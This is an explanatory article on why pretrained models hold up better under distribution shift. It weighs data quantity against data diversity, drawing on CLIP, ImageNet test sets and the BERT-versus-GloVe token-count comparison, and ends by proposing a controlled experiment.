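# Why pretraining makes models more robust: data quantity, data diversity and the limits of both explanations

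## Pretraining, distribution shift and how robustness is measured

Pretraining means training a machine-learning model on a large, general dataset before applying it to a particular task. Engineers adopted it mainly because it raises accuracy, especially on tasks with few labelled examples. Models usually lose accuracy when they are used on data that differ from the task's training data, but pretrained models tend to lose less than models trained only on the task.

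Researchers do not agree on why pretraining makes models more robust. Pretraining sets are larger than task datasets, but they are also more varied, they may contain examples much like the supposedly unfamiliar test data, and models often learn from them by different methods. These differences tend to occur together, so the cause is hard to isolate. The answer matters to anyone who assembles a pretraining dataset, because they have to choose which data to include. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues pointed out in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) that the web already offered more captioned images than a model could train on in a reasonable time.

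### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot use

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is the standard example of pretraining on text. Its developers hid some of the words in a large body of English prose and trained the network to guess them. The hidden words served as the answers, so nobody had to label the data. To predict the star rating of a product review, an engineer can add a small output layer to BERT and continue training it on reviews with known ratings. This further training of a pretrained model on data for one task is called fine-tuning.

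For images, the usual example is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for a caption. Training on 400 million captioned images from the web moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together, relative to those of mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, the user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the class whose caption vector is closest to the image's vector. This is called zero-shot use, which means applying a pretrained model to a task without training it on that task's data. Users can also fine-tune CLIP, and whether they do so substantially affects its robustness.

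### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between a task's training data and its test data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, describes the data as a mixture of domains, such as cameras, hospitals, countries or reviewers. Each domain d has its own distribution P_d, and the training distribution is the weighted sum Σ q_d P_d. A shift is a change in the weights q_d between training and testing. In the harder case, the test domains have zero weight in training, so the model is tested on data from hospitals or cameras that were absent from its training data. In the milder case, every test domain appears in training, but in different proportions.

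A shift can be as ordinary as a change of reviewers. In their product review data, the test reviews come from people who wrote none of the training reviews, so a model that has learned how one group uses stars must handle reviews from another. People use stars differently. For example, one reviewer gives five stars to shoes whose colour "fades very quickly", while another gives four to an article that works well but tilts forward a little.

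Test data from the same source as the task's reference data are in-distribution (ID), and test data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). These terms are harder to apply to pretrained models, because it is difficult to say what belongs to the distribution of several hundred million web images. The common convention defines the terms by the task and ignores the pretraining data. For a model that classifies ImageNet categories, ImageNet photographs count as ID even if the model never trained on ImageNet.

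Shifts can also be natural or synthetic. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images from another source. Synthetic shifts come from altering existing images by computer, for example by adding noise, blur or artificial fog. Adversarial attacks are an extreme kind of synthetic shift, in which an algorithm searches for a tiny change to the pixels that will make a given model fail.

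Fog is easier to simulate than new photographs are to collect, but robustness to simulated shifts mostly does not carry over to natural ones. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Robustness to corruptions was only weakly correlated with robustness on a newly collected photographic test set (0.24), and robustness to adversarial attacks was essentially uncorrelated with it (−0.05). Pretraining also seems to help mainly with natural shifts. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP was more robust than standard models on natural shifts but generally not on the benchmark's other tests.

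### The image test sets

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet and five related test sets. ImageNet contains photographs, many from the image-hosting site Flickr, sorted into 1,000 classes. Its standard training set has about 1.28 million images. The five related test sets use different pictures from all or some of the same classes.

| Test set | What it contains | ImageNet classes covered |
|---|---|---|
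| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 new photographs, gathered and labelled by the original procedure | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions: paintings, sculptures, patterns | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, misclassified | 200 |
| ObjectNet | Real objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 113 |

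When a test set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, researchers compute ID accuracy on those classes so that the two accuracies are comparable.

ImageNetV2 looks like the mildest shift of the five. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built it by following the original procedure as closely as they could, down to the Flickr upload dates and the instructions to the paid labellers. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. The new images appear to be slightly harder for the models. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. But people do about equally well on both sets, so the new images don't make a drop in accuracy inevitable.

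Accuracy on ImageNet-A follows an unusual pattern because the dataset was filtered using a ResNet-50. Models weaker than that ResNet-50 score close to chance, while for stronger models each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Several studies exclude ImageNet-A for this reason.

iWildCam is a different sort of test, closer to a working application. Camera traps, which are cameras that heat or motion sets off, supply 203,029 photographs from 323 locations, and the model has to name the animal. There are 182 classes, one of them "empty", which accounts for about a third of the pictures. In the version by Koh and colleagues, models train on 129,809 images from 243 traps. The ID test set holds 8,154 images from the same traps on other days. The OOD test set holds 42,791 images from 48 traps that are absent from training. Lighting, camera angle,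 vegetation and the local mix of species all change from trap to trap, so a model can do well at home by learning which animal tends to turn up in front of which bush, and this knowledge is worthless elsewhere.

### The generalization gap

The simplest measure of robustness is the generalization gap, which here means a model's ID score minus its OOD score. (The phrase often refers to other differences, such as the one between training and test error.) The usual score on iWildCam is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Koh and colleagues' baseline network scored 47.0 on camera traps seen in training and 31.0 on new ones, a gap of 16 points. Its accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the score used. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so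 the large drop in macro F1 occurred even with pretraining.

OOD accuracy alone is not enough to compare how robust models are. Taori and colleagues give an example in which one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate under shift, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Its lead under shift may come entirely from being a better classifier in general. To find out, one needs to know what an ordinary model with 90% ID accuracy would score under the same shift.

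### The linear trend and effective robustness

Ordinary models turn out to be very predictable in this respect. Plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical, and the points fall close to a line. Recht and colleagues found that on ImageNetV2, in percentage points,

acc_OOD ≈ 1.11 × acc_ID − 20.2.

Taori and colleagues found similar trends on several other natural shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) then trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and extended the result to satellite images, wildlife photographs and rendered objects. Changing the architecture, the settings, the length of training or the number of training images from the same source almost always moved a model along the line.

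A straight line in raw percentages cannot be exactly right, because the formula above predicts a negative accuracy for any model below about 18%. Researchers therefore transform both axes before fitting the line. Taori and colleagues use the logit, ln(x/(1−x)), and Miller and colleagues mostly use the closely related probit, the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution. Both map accuracies between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line and make the fits tighter.

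Effective robustness is the height of a model above this trend:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

f is the model under study, and β is the fitted curve, which predicts a baseline model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. The baseline models are usually networks trained on ImageNet in the standard way. Any model on this curve has ρ = 0, regardless of its accuracy.

On ImageNetV2, the formula predicts that a typical ImageNet model with 75% ID accuracy will score 1.11 × 75 − 20.2, or about 63%, a drop of 12 points. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP models drop by only about 6 points. A CLIP model with 75% ID accuracy would therefore score about 69%, and its effective robustness would be 69 − 63 = 6 points.

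The two measures agree in that example, where CLIP's gap is 6 points smaller and its effective robustness is 6 points higher. They must agree whenever two models have the same ID accuracy. When the ID accuracies differ, a model can have a small gap and no effective robustness. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and found a steeper line, acc_OOD ≈ 1.69 × acc_ID − 72.7. The accuracy of an older network, cudaconvnet, fell from 88.5% on the original test set to 77.5% on the new one, a gap of 11.0 points. A later network, a Wide ResNet, fell from 95.9% to 89.7%, a gap of 6.2 points. The line predicts 76.9% for the first and 89.4% for the second, so both are within a point of it, even though the Wide ResNet's gap is little more than half as large. Because the slope is greater than 1, the gap predicted by the line shrinks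 as ID accuracy rises, which accounts for the Wide ResNet's smaller gap.

Apparent gains of this kind are still common. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing disturbances, larger models had better OOD accuracy, but this advantage disappeared after controlling for ID accuracy. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies a similar correction to language models before comparing their results across OOD test sets.

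Effective robustness can also mislead if readers treat it as a measure of usefulness. Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes. Training against adversarial attacks gave models an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames, but it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. These models were above the line because their accuracy on the standard test had also fallen.

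CLIP, by contrast, lost almost all of its effective robustness when its developers fitted a simple classifier to its features using ImageNet's training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, while average accuracy on seven natural shifts fell slightly. Effective robustness dropped because the baseline predicts much higher OOD accuracy for a model that accurate on ImageNet.

### Why there is a line, and how a model might leave it

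Miller and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of the trend, and it bears directly on pretraining. Take two classes whose examples form round Gaussian clouds, centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. The shift multiplies the centres by a factor a and the spread by a factor g, and it also pushes the first centre by an amount c in a random direction Δ (and the second centre the opposite way). For a linear classifier with weight vector θ, a line of algebra gives

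Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (a/g) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (c/gσ) · (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖,

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit. The first term is a straight line, the same for every classifier. The second depends on how well the classifier's direction happens to match the direction of the shift. In a space of many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed without knowledge of it, so this term is close to zero and all the classifiers land on the line.

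That argument requires θ to be independent of Δ, which is true for a model trained only on the task's own data. It may not be true for a pretrained model, because the pretraining data can carry information about the shift, and the model can then rise above the line. If the same reasoning applies to real photographs, which are not Gaussian, pretraining should help when the pretraining data contain information about the coming shift that the task data lack. Experiments loosely fit this prediction. Pretraining on ImageNet lifts models onto a separate, higher line on iWildCam, but on satellite images it moves them along the original line.

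The trend has exceptions. In Camelyon17, a tissue image dataset whose test images come from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy range from about 50% (chance) to 95% OOD. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data can also break the trend if the model trains long enough to fit them. Neither β nor ρ has a clear meaning when there is no line.

The choice of ID test set is a more serious difficulty for work on pretraining. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP models that they had trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ID accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was measured on held-out YFCC images. Each group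 scores low on the other's training distribution, so the baseline predicts low OOD accuracy for it, and its actual OOD accuracy looks high by comparison. To correct for this, they predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies, fitting a plane instead of a line. With this change, the average effective robustness of models trained on 15 million image-text pairs from LAION, a web-crawled collection, dropped from 5.96 points to 0.00.

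The extra accuracy on sketches and paintings is still real. Effective robustness is usually measured with ImageNet alone as the reference, which is useful in practice for predicting which of two models with equal ImageNet accuracy will do better on other datasets. The version with two references measures whether a model does better than its results on both training sources would predict. It works only when the training data are known, so it can't be used on OpenAI's own CLIP models. Most studies of CLIP use ImageNet alone, so their figures for effective robustness are comparisons with ImageNet-trained models.

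### The candidate explanations

There are four competing explanations for the points above the line. The first is data quantity, the idea that a model trained on more examples of any kind learns more features that survive a shift. The second is data diversity, the idea that a model that has seen objects in many styles, places and poses depends less on the peculiarities of any one dataset. The third is exposure to the test domain. A pretraining set from the web may already contain many sketches and paintings, in which case test images of those kinds are not unfamiliar to the model. The fourth is the training method, such as CLIP's use of captions instead of class labels, which might produce more robust features even from the same images.

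## The 2020 finding and the token-count comparison

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found that BERT and its relatives usually lost less accuracy than older language models on text that differed from the training data. The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the amount of pretraining data explains this. BERT had trained on roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while GloVe, a collection of word vectors that several of the less robust models relied on, had trained on roughly 840 billion. If more data were enough to make a model robust, the models that used GloVe should have been more robust than BERT.

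This argument takes up one sentence of the paper. It is partly right, but the two numbers measure different things, and GloVe and BERT also provide very different things to the model that does the task.

### Seven datasets and thirteen models

Hendrycks and colleagues made their shifts out of seven existing datasets. Most of these record where each example came from, so the researchers could train on one part and test on another. With the two sets of film reviews, they trained on one set and tested on the other.

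| Dataset | Task | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | Decide whether a film review is positive | Short reviews by experts, long reviews by the public |
| Yelp | Decide whether a restaurant review is positive | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants |
| Amazon | Predict a product review's star rating | Five kinds of clothing, plus music and films |
| STS-B | Rate how similar two sentences are | Image captions and video captions; news headlines and news paraphrases |
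| ReCoRD | Answer a question about a news article | CNN and the Daily Mail |
| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | Telephone calls, letters and face-to-face conversations |

The scores are accuracies, except that STS-B uses the correlation between the model's similarity ratings and human ones, and ReCoRD uses the share of answers that match exactly.

The thirteen models were of three kinds. The simplest was a bag of words, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. Others used word embeddings from word2vec or GloVe, which give each word one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. Some of these models averaged the vectors, some read them in order with an LSTM (a network that carries a memory from word to word), and some scanned short stretches of text with a convolutional network, or ConvNet. For reading comprehension, the word-embedding model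 was DocQA, an existing question-answering system, with GloVe vectors.

The remaining models were Transformers, which recompute each word's vector, layer by layer, from the vectors of the words around it. They were BERT in two sizes, Base and Large; RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained on more text; ALBERT, a variant with fewer parameters; and DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT.

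The word-embedding models use pretrained embeddings, although Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes describe the models as having no pretraining. Only the LSTM or ConvNet on top of the embeddings is trained from scratch. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of pretraining, which is why it is worth comparing how much text each kind used.

### The scores under shift

The table gives selected results, with the ID score first and the OOD score second. The first two rows are correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies in percent.

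| Trained on → tested on | GloVe + LSTM | GloVe + ConvNet | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions → video captions | 79.8 → 43.1 | 81.8 → 57.8 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Headlines → news paraphrases | 69.9 → 25.4 | 69.6 → 10.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.4 → 82.1 | 84.8 → 81.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
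| IMDb → SST-2 | 91.3 → 79.9 | 91.0 → 80.0 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Chinese → American restaurants | 89.2 → 85.6 | 89.0 → 90.2 | 90.4 → 88.8 | 90.8 → 91.8 | 92.4 → 92.4 |

The contrast is most striking on captions, where the paper reports that an LSTM declined by over 35% while RoBERTa slightly improved. The 35% is in points of correlation, so the LSTM lost nearly half its score. But RoBERTa lost 15.8 points and BERT Large lost 24.7 in the shift from headlines to news paraphrases.

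On both of these shifts the Transformers also had much higher ID scores, so the gaps alone do not prove that they have greater effective robustness. The film reviews allow a fairer comparison because, after training on IMDb, the GloVe ConvNet and BERT Base had nearly the same ID accuracy, 91.0% and 91.8%. On SST-2, the ConvNet scored 80.0% and BERT Base 87.6%. The best older model on that test, a ConvNet with word2vec vectors, reached 83.0%, also with an ID accuracy of 91.0%. BERT's lead under this shift is much too large to come from its slightly higher ID accuracy.

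In the opposite direction, from SST-2 to IMDb, the gap is misleading. The GloVe ConvNet lost 3.8 points, less than BERT Base (4.4) or BERT Large (5.3), but it had started 7 points below BERT Base and was still 6.5 points below it on IMDb.

Some of the shifts were mild, at least for the Transformers. On restaurant reviews, no Transformer lost as much as 3 points on any pair of cuisines, while most of the older models lost between 5 and 10 on their worst pair. But a GloVe ConvNet trained on Chinese restaurants beat BERT Base on all three other cuisines. BERT Base also did well on MNLI, scoring 81.4% on the telephone calls it had trained on, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. The full MNLI results cover only four Transformers, so they do not show whether a GloVe model would have done worse.

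Another problem is that two test sets can differ in difficulty, as ReCoRD illustrates. When models were trained on CNN articles and tested on Daily Mail articles, DocQA lost 9.3 points and BERT Base lost 6.6, while RoBERTa gained 0.7. In the reverse direction, DocQA gained 6.2 points, BERT Base gained 3.6 and RoBERTa stayed at 73.0. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the Daily Mail questions are probably harder, so part of the drop from CNN to the Daily Mail probably reflects question difficulty rather than fragility.

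On Amazon reviews, BERT Base moved easily between men's, women's and baby clothing, but it struggled when it went from baby clothing to music.

The robustness gap was no smaller in larger versions of BERT or ALBERT, although it usually is in larger image classifiers. Compression may hurt robustness, since DistilBERT lost 10.2 points from CNN to the Daily Mail, compared with 6.6 for BERT Base.

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023) argues that the distribution shifts in earlier studies of language models are commonly too easy, and it proposes a harder benchmark of 20 datasets. *GLUE-X* (2022), which includes 15 datasets for OOD testing, treats OOD generalization as an unsolved problem for pretrained language models. The 2020 results are good evidence that BERT-type models are more robust than models built on word vectors, but weaker evidence that they are robust in absolute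 terms.

### Recognizing unfamiliar text

A model can also be robust by detecting when an input is unlike its training data, so that it can decline to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by giving classifiers trained on SST-2 a mix of film reviews and text from five other sources, such as newsgroup posts about motorcycles and computer hardware. They gave each input x an anomaly score of −max p(y|x), the negative of the highest probability that the model gives to any label. The less confident the model is, the higher the score, and the input is treated as more likely to be foreign.

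The researchers set the threshold so that the detector caught 95% of the foreign text, then counted how many ordinary film reviews it also flagged. A detector that guesses at random would flag 95% of them. On average, the bag of words flagged 88%, the LSTM with GloVe vectors 85%, BERT Base 33% and BERT Large 30.5%. When the foreign text was newsgroup posts, the bag of words flagged every film review, so it was more confident about the posts than about the reviews.

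RoBERTa flagged 43%, more than either BERT, despite its much larger pretraining set. On a second measure, the probability that a foreign text gets a higher anomaly score than a film review, all three models scored 88 to 89%. RoBERTa's extra text did little or nothing to improve its results on these two measures, whatever it did for accuracy under shift.

### The explanations they weighed

The first explanation Hendrycks and colleagues considered is that pretrained models are simply more accurate. They call this explanation flawed because higher accuracy does not reliably shrink the gap between ID and OOD scores. That reasoning is not quite sufficient, since a more accurate model should have higher OOD accuracy even if its gap stays the same. But the comparison on IMDb, where a GloVe model and BERT have nearly the same ID accuracy, supports their conclusion.

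The 2020 paper suggests that diverse pretraining data is a partial explanation, because varied data had improved robustness in image models. It also cites RoBERTa, which was more robust than BERT Large and had trained on a larger and more varied set of texts. The amount of data might matter too, but it cannot fully explain the difference, because GloVe word vectors were also trained on a large amount of text and models using them were less robust. The paper's third possible explanation is self-supervised training, in which a model learns by predicting parts of unlabelled data, though GloVe also learns from unlabelled text.

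So the case against data quantity depends entirely on the comparison with GloVe. Judging that comparison requires knowing how each method uses its tokens.

### How GloVe and BERT learn from text

GloVe does not train on sentences directly. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, first go through the corpus once and count how often each pair of words occurs close together, usually within ten words in either direction. A pair that is d words apart adds 1/d to the count, so near neighbours matter more. The result is a huge table X, in which X_ij is the weighted number of times that word j appears near word i. The vectors are then fitted to this table by minimizing

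J = Σ f(X_ij) · (w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j − ln X_ij)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of words. Here w_i is the vector of word i, w̃_j is a second vector that word j has in its role as a neighbour, and b_i and b̃_j are numbers that absorb how common each word is. In other words, the dot product of two vectors should match the logarithm of how often the two words occur together. The weight f(x) is (x/100)^¾ for counts below 100 and 1 above that, which keeps rare, noisy pairs from counting too much and very common ones from dominating.

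One of their examples shows how the vectors come to encode meaning. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was only 0.085 times as likely. A good fit therefore requires (w_ice − w_steam) · w̃_solid to be about ln 8.9, or 2.2, and the same product with "gas" to be about −2.5. "Water" is about equally likely to occur near either word, so its product is close to zero. As a result, the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" comes to represent the difference between solids and gases.

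*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) trained a network on whole sentences. The training procedure picked 15% of the tokens at random for the network to predict from the words on both sides. In "my dog is hairy", the word to predict might be "hairy". A blank replaced the chosen word 80% of the time, a random word replaced it 10% of the time (giving "my dog is apple"), and it stayed unchanged the other 10%. Since any visible word might be a target or a random replacement, the network had to maintain a sensible vector for every word in the sentence. The network also learned to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text.

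The methods also differ in what they provide to the task model. GloVe provides a lookup table, so the task model gets the same 300 numbers for "love" in "I love this film" and "I wanted to love this film". The LSTM or ConvNet then has to learn how words combine, including the effects of negation, irony and the word "wanted", from the task's own training data. If that data consists of long reviews by the public, it may learn patterns that are useless for short reviews by critics. BERT provides a whole pretrained network, with 12 layers in BERT Base, and only the output layer starts from scratch. Before fine-tuning on film reviews begins, the pretrained layers have already had extensive training in representing what a word means in its sentence.

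Parameter count does not explain the difference. Stanford NLP, which distributes GloVe, lists the 840-billion-token release as containing 2.2 million words with 300 numbers each, or 660 million numbers in total. That is six times BERT Base's 110 million parameters, but none of the GloVe numbers specify how to combine words.

### What the token counts measure

BERT's 3 billion is the size of its corpus. Devlin and colleagues used a collection of books (800 million words) and the English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words), which makes 3.3 billion words. The comparison with GloVe then gives a ratio of

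840 / 3 = 280,

or about 255 with the more exact 3.3. These are words, and BERT splits rare words into pieces, so the number of tokens is somewhat higher. Peng and Decker (2026), in *What Survives a Loop?*, estimate it at 3.8 billion from the size of the files, which would make the ratio about 220. The unit makes little difference here.

Repetition matters far more. BERT went through its corpus many times. Training took 1 million steps, each on 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens:

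256 × 512 × 1,000,000 ≈ 131 billion tokens.

That is about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words, as Devlin and colleagues report. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) also lists 131 billion tokens for BERT Large. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) gives 137 billion, the result of rounding a million steps up to 2²⁰. GloVe's 840 billion tokens are only 6.4 times BERT Large's 131 billion.

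But 131 billion is probably too high. To save time, Devlin and colleagues used sequences of just 128 tokens for the first 90% of the steps. If those steps also had 256 sequences each, the total is

256 × (900,000 × 128 + 100,000 × 512) ≈ 42.6 billion tokens,

as Peng and Decker calculate. That would be about 13 passes, not 40, and the ratio to GloVe would be about 20. The figure of 40 passes seems to assume full-length sequences throughout.

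RoBERTa, by contrast, processed more tokens in training than GloVe. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) trained for 500,000 steps on batches of about 8,000 full-length sequences. With 8,192 sequences of 512 tokens per step, that makes about 2.1 trillion tokens, two and a half times GloVe's 840 billion. The corpus was 160 gigabytes of text, or about 38 billion tokens by Peng and Decker's estimate, so training went through it about 55 times.

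| Model | Size of the corpus | Tokens processed, repeats included |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, largest release | 840 billion tokens | 840 billion, read once to make the table of counts |
| BERT | 3.3 billion words, about 3.8 billion tokens | 43 to 131 billion |
| RoBERTa | About 38 billion tokens | About 2.1 trillion |

Data quantity could therefore explain why RoBERTa, which processed the most text, was the most robust model in most of these tests. BERT would still be an exception, since it was more robust than GloVe despite processing less text by any count.

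However, it is not obvious that repeats should count for BERT and not for GloVe. GloVe reads the text once, but Pennington and colleagues then fitted 300-dimensional vectors in 100 rounds over the table of counts. Counting each round as another pass over the text would give GloVe 84 trillion tokens, over 600 times as many as BERT. That would be a poor way to count, because a round over the table is much less work than a pass over the text and much less informative, but it shows that there is no single correct ratio. Corpus size is defined in the same way for both methods, and by that measure GloVe had over 200 times as much text as BERT and about 22 times as much as RoBERTa.

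GloVe also benefits less and less from additional text. Pennington and colleagues estimate that the number of distinct word pairs in the table grows roughly as the corpus size to the power 0.8. At that rate, 280 times as much text gives about 90 times as many pairs. Once a pair's count reaches 100, it has full weight in the loss, so further occurrences only make the count more precise. BERT can learn something from the thousandth sentence containing "ice" and "solid" if the sentence is built in an unusual way, while GloVe only adds a little to a few counts.

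The token-count comparison depends on which GloVe release the models used. Hendrycks and colleagues do not name it, but their figure of 840 billion tokens suggests that it was the largest, the only one of that size. Stanford NLP also offers vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire text (6 billion tokens), Twitter (27 billion) and a smaller web crawl (42 billion). Pennington and colleagues based their main results on corpora of up to 42 billion tokens and mentioned the largest one only in a footnote. If the models used the 6-billion-token release, GloVe's corpus was less than twice the size of BERT's, BERT processed several times more text, and the experiment would provide very little evidence about the effect of data quantity.

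### What the comparison rules out

If it was the largest release, a method that reduces text to counts of neighbouring words did worse with 840 billion tokens than BERT did with a few billion, so robustness depends on more than the number of tokens.

This leaves open whether training either BERT or GloVe on more text would make it more robust. The two methods differ in so many ways that the disadvantages of a lookup table could hide a real benefit of GloVe's extra text. The comparison therefore does not show that quantity is irrelevant.

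Token counts also predict ordinary accuracy poorly when the models differ. Peng and Decker trained small language models that run text through the same layers four times, using 3 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, two of them answered 45% and 46% of a set of commonsense questions correctly. GPT-Neo-125M, an older model of about the same size whose developers report 300 billion training tokens, reached 43.5%. OPT-125M, whose corpus had about 180 billion tokens, scored highest, at 49.3%.

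The little evidence about quantity within the word-embedding family is mixed. Pennington and colleagues trained GloVe on corpora of different sizes and tested the vectors on analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?". Going from 1.6 billion to 42 billion tokens raised accuracy from 70.3% to 75.0%. More text always helped on questions about grammar, but on questions about meaning, vectors from 1.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia did better than vectors from 4.3 billion tokens of news, probably because many of the questions are about cities and countries, which Wikipedia covers thoroughly. So the kind of text could matter more than the amount, even with the same method. However, these tests measure the quality of the vectors and involve no shift between training and test data.

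The results of Hendrycks and colleagues also allow a check on the effect of data quantity, by comparing word2vec with GloVe. The standard word2vec vectors were trained on about 100 billion words of news, so if the experiment used these, GloVe had about eight times as much text. The results include 18 direct comparisons, covering two film-review shifts and four sentence-similarity shifts, each with three ways of combining the vectors. GloVe had the smaller gap in 10 and word2vec in 8. GloVe's gap was smaller every time with an LSTM, while word2vec's was usually smaller with a ConvNet or a simple average. These results don't point to a strong effect of quantity, but word2vec and GloVe also differ in method, and each figure is a single score with no indication of how much it would vary between training runs.

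The comparison also counts against diversity as an explanation, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention. GloVe's 840 billion tokens come from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages of every kind, while BERT's come from books and one encyclopedia. The web crawl surely covers more sources, topics and styles, although nobody in this comparison measured diversity. If GloVe's fragility shows that quantity is not the complete explanation, it shows the same for diversity. A lookup table merges all uses of a word into one vector, so it plausibly cannot make use of diverse text, but it is equally plausible that it cannot make use of a large quantity of text.

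### Why RoBERTa against BERT does not settle it

RoBERTa and BERT Large are a much better pair to compare. They have the same architecture, except that RoBERTa has a larger vocabulary, and both learn by predicting hidden words. RoBERTa had a smaller gap on nearly all the film-review, caption and news shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as a sign that diverse data improve robustness, but several things changed at once between the two models.

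Liu and colleagues added three collections to BERT's books and Wikipedia: 63 million news articles, web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and web text in the style of stories. This made the corpus ten times larger and its sources more varied. They trained on 16 to 50 times as many tokens, depending on how one counts BERT's. They also dropped the task of judging whether two passages belong together, chose new words to hide on each pass, used much larger batches and changed how the text is split into tokens.

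They did separate some of these changes, but measured only ID accuracy. They tested models on the same MNLI and SST-2 tasks as before, using the standard development sets, which are labelled examples kept out of training.

| Model | Pretraining text | Tokens processed | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | Books and Wikipedia | 43 to 131 billion | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | Books and Wikipedia | 0.4 trillion | 89.0 | 95.3 |
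| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | All five corpora | 0.4 trillion | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa, 300,000 steps | All five corpora | 1.3 trillion | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| RoBERTa, 500,000 steps | All five corpora | 2.1 trillion | 90.2 | 96.4 |

RoBERTa gained 3.6 points on MNLI, of which 2.4 came from the better procedure and more passes over the same books and articles. Using ten times as much text added 0.3 points, and training five times as long on it added another 0.9. The pattern on SST-2 is almost the same. New text thus contributed least to ID accuracy. It could contribute more to robustness, since new kinds of text might matter most on new kinds of test, but checking this would require running the intermediate models on shifted data.

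Moving from books and Wikipedia to all five corpora increased both the variety and the amount of text, so even this step does not isolate the effect of diversity. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their experiments conflate data quantity and diversity, and they leave the question to future work.

ReCoRD consists of news articles, as does nearly half of RoBERTa's corpus, while BERT's corpus had no news collection. RoBERTa's steady scores on CNN and the Daily Mail could therefore reflect familiarity with news. If so, they are evidence that exposure to the test domain helps, and only indirect evidence that diversity does.

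### An experiment that would separate the causes

RoBERTa's own corpora would be enough for a controlled test. The news collection has 76 gigabytes of text, so one could train four models that differ only in their pretraining data:

| | News only | Equal parts of all five corpora, as far as they go |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | Model A | Model B |
| 76 GB | Model C | Model D |

Everything else would stay the same, including the architecture, the hidden-word task, the batch size and the number of steps. If C is more robust than A, the amount of unique text matters when the source is fixed. If B is more robust than A, the number of sources matters when the amount is fixed. Comparing D with C shows whether the effect of more sources persists with more text, and comparing D with B shows whether the effect of more text persists with more sources. For example, extra text might help only when it comes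 from new sources, in which case D would beat B by more than C beats A.

Training length needs separate treatment, because the three quantities are tied together:

tokens processed = unique tokens × number of passes.

With the same number of steps, the models trained on 16 gigabytes go through their text almost five times as often as those trained on 76 gigabytes. Any disadvantage could therefore come from too much repetition or too little text. To help tell these apart, one would save checkpoints of all four models at several points in training and compare them both after equal numbers of steps and after equal numbers of passes through their text.

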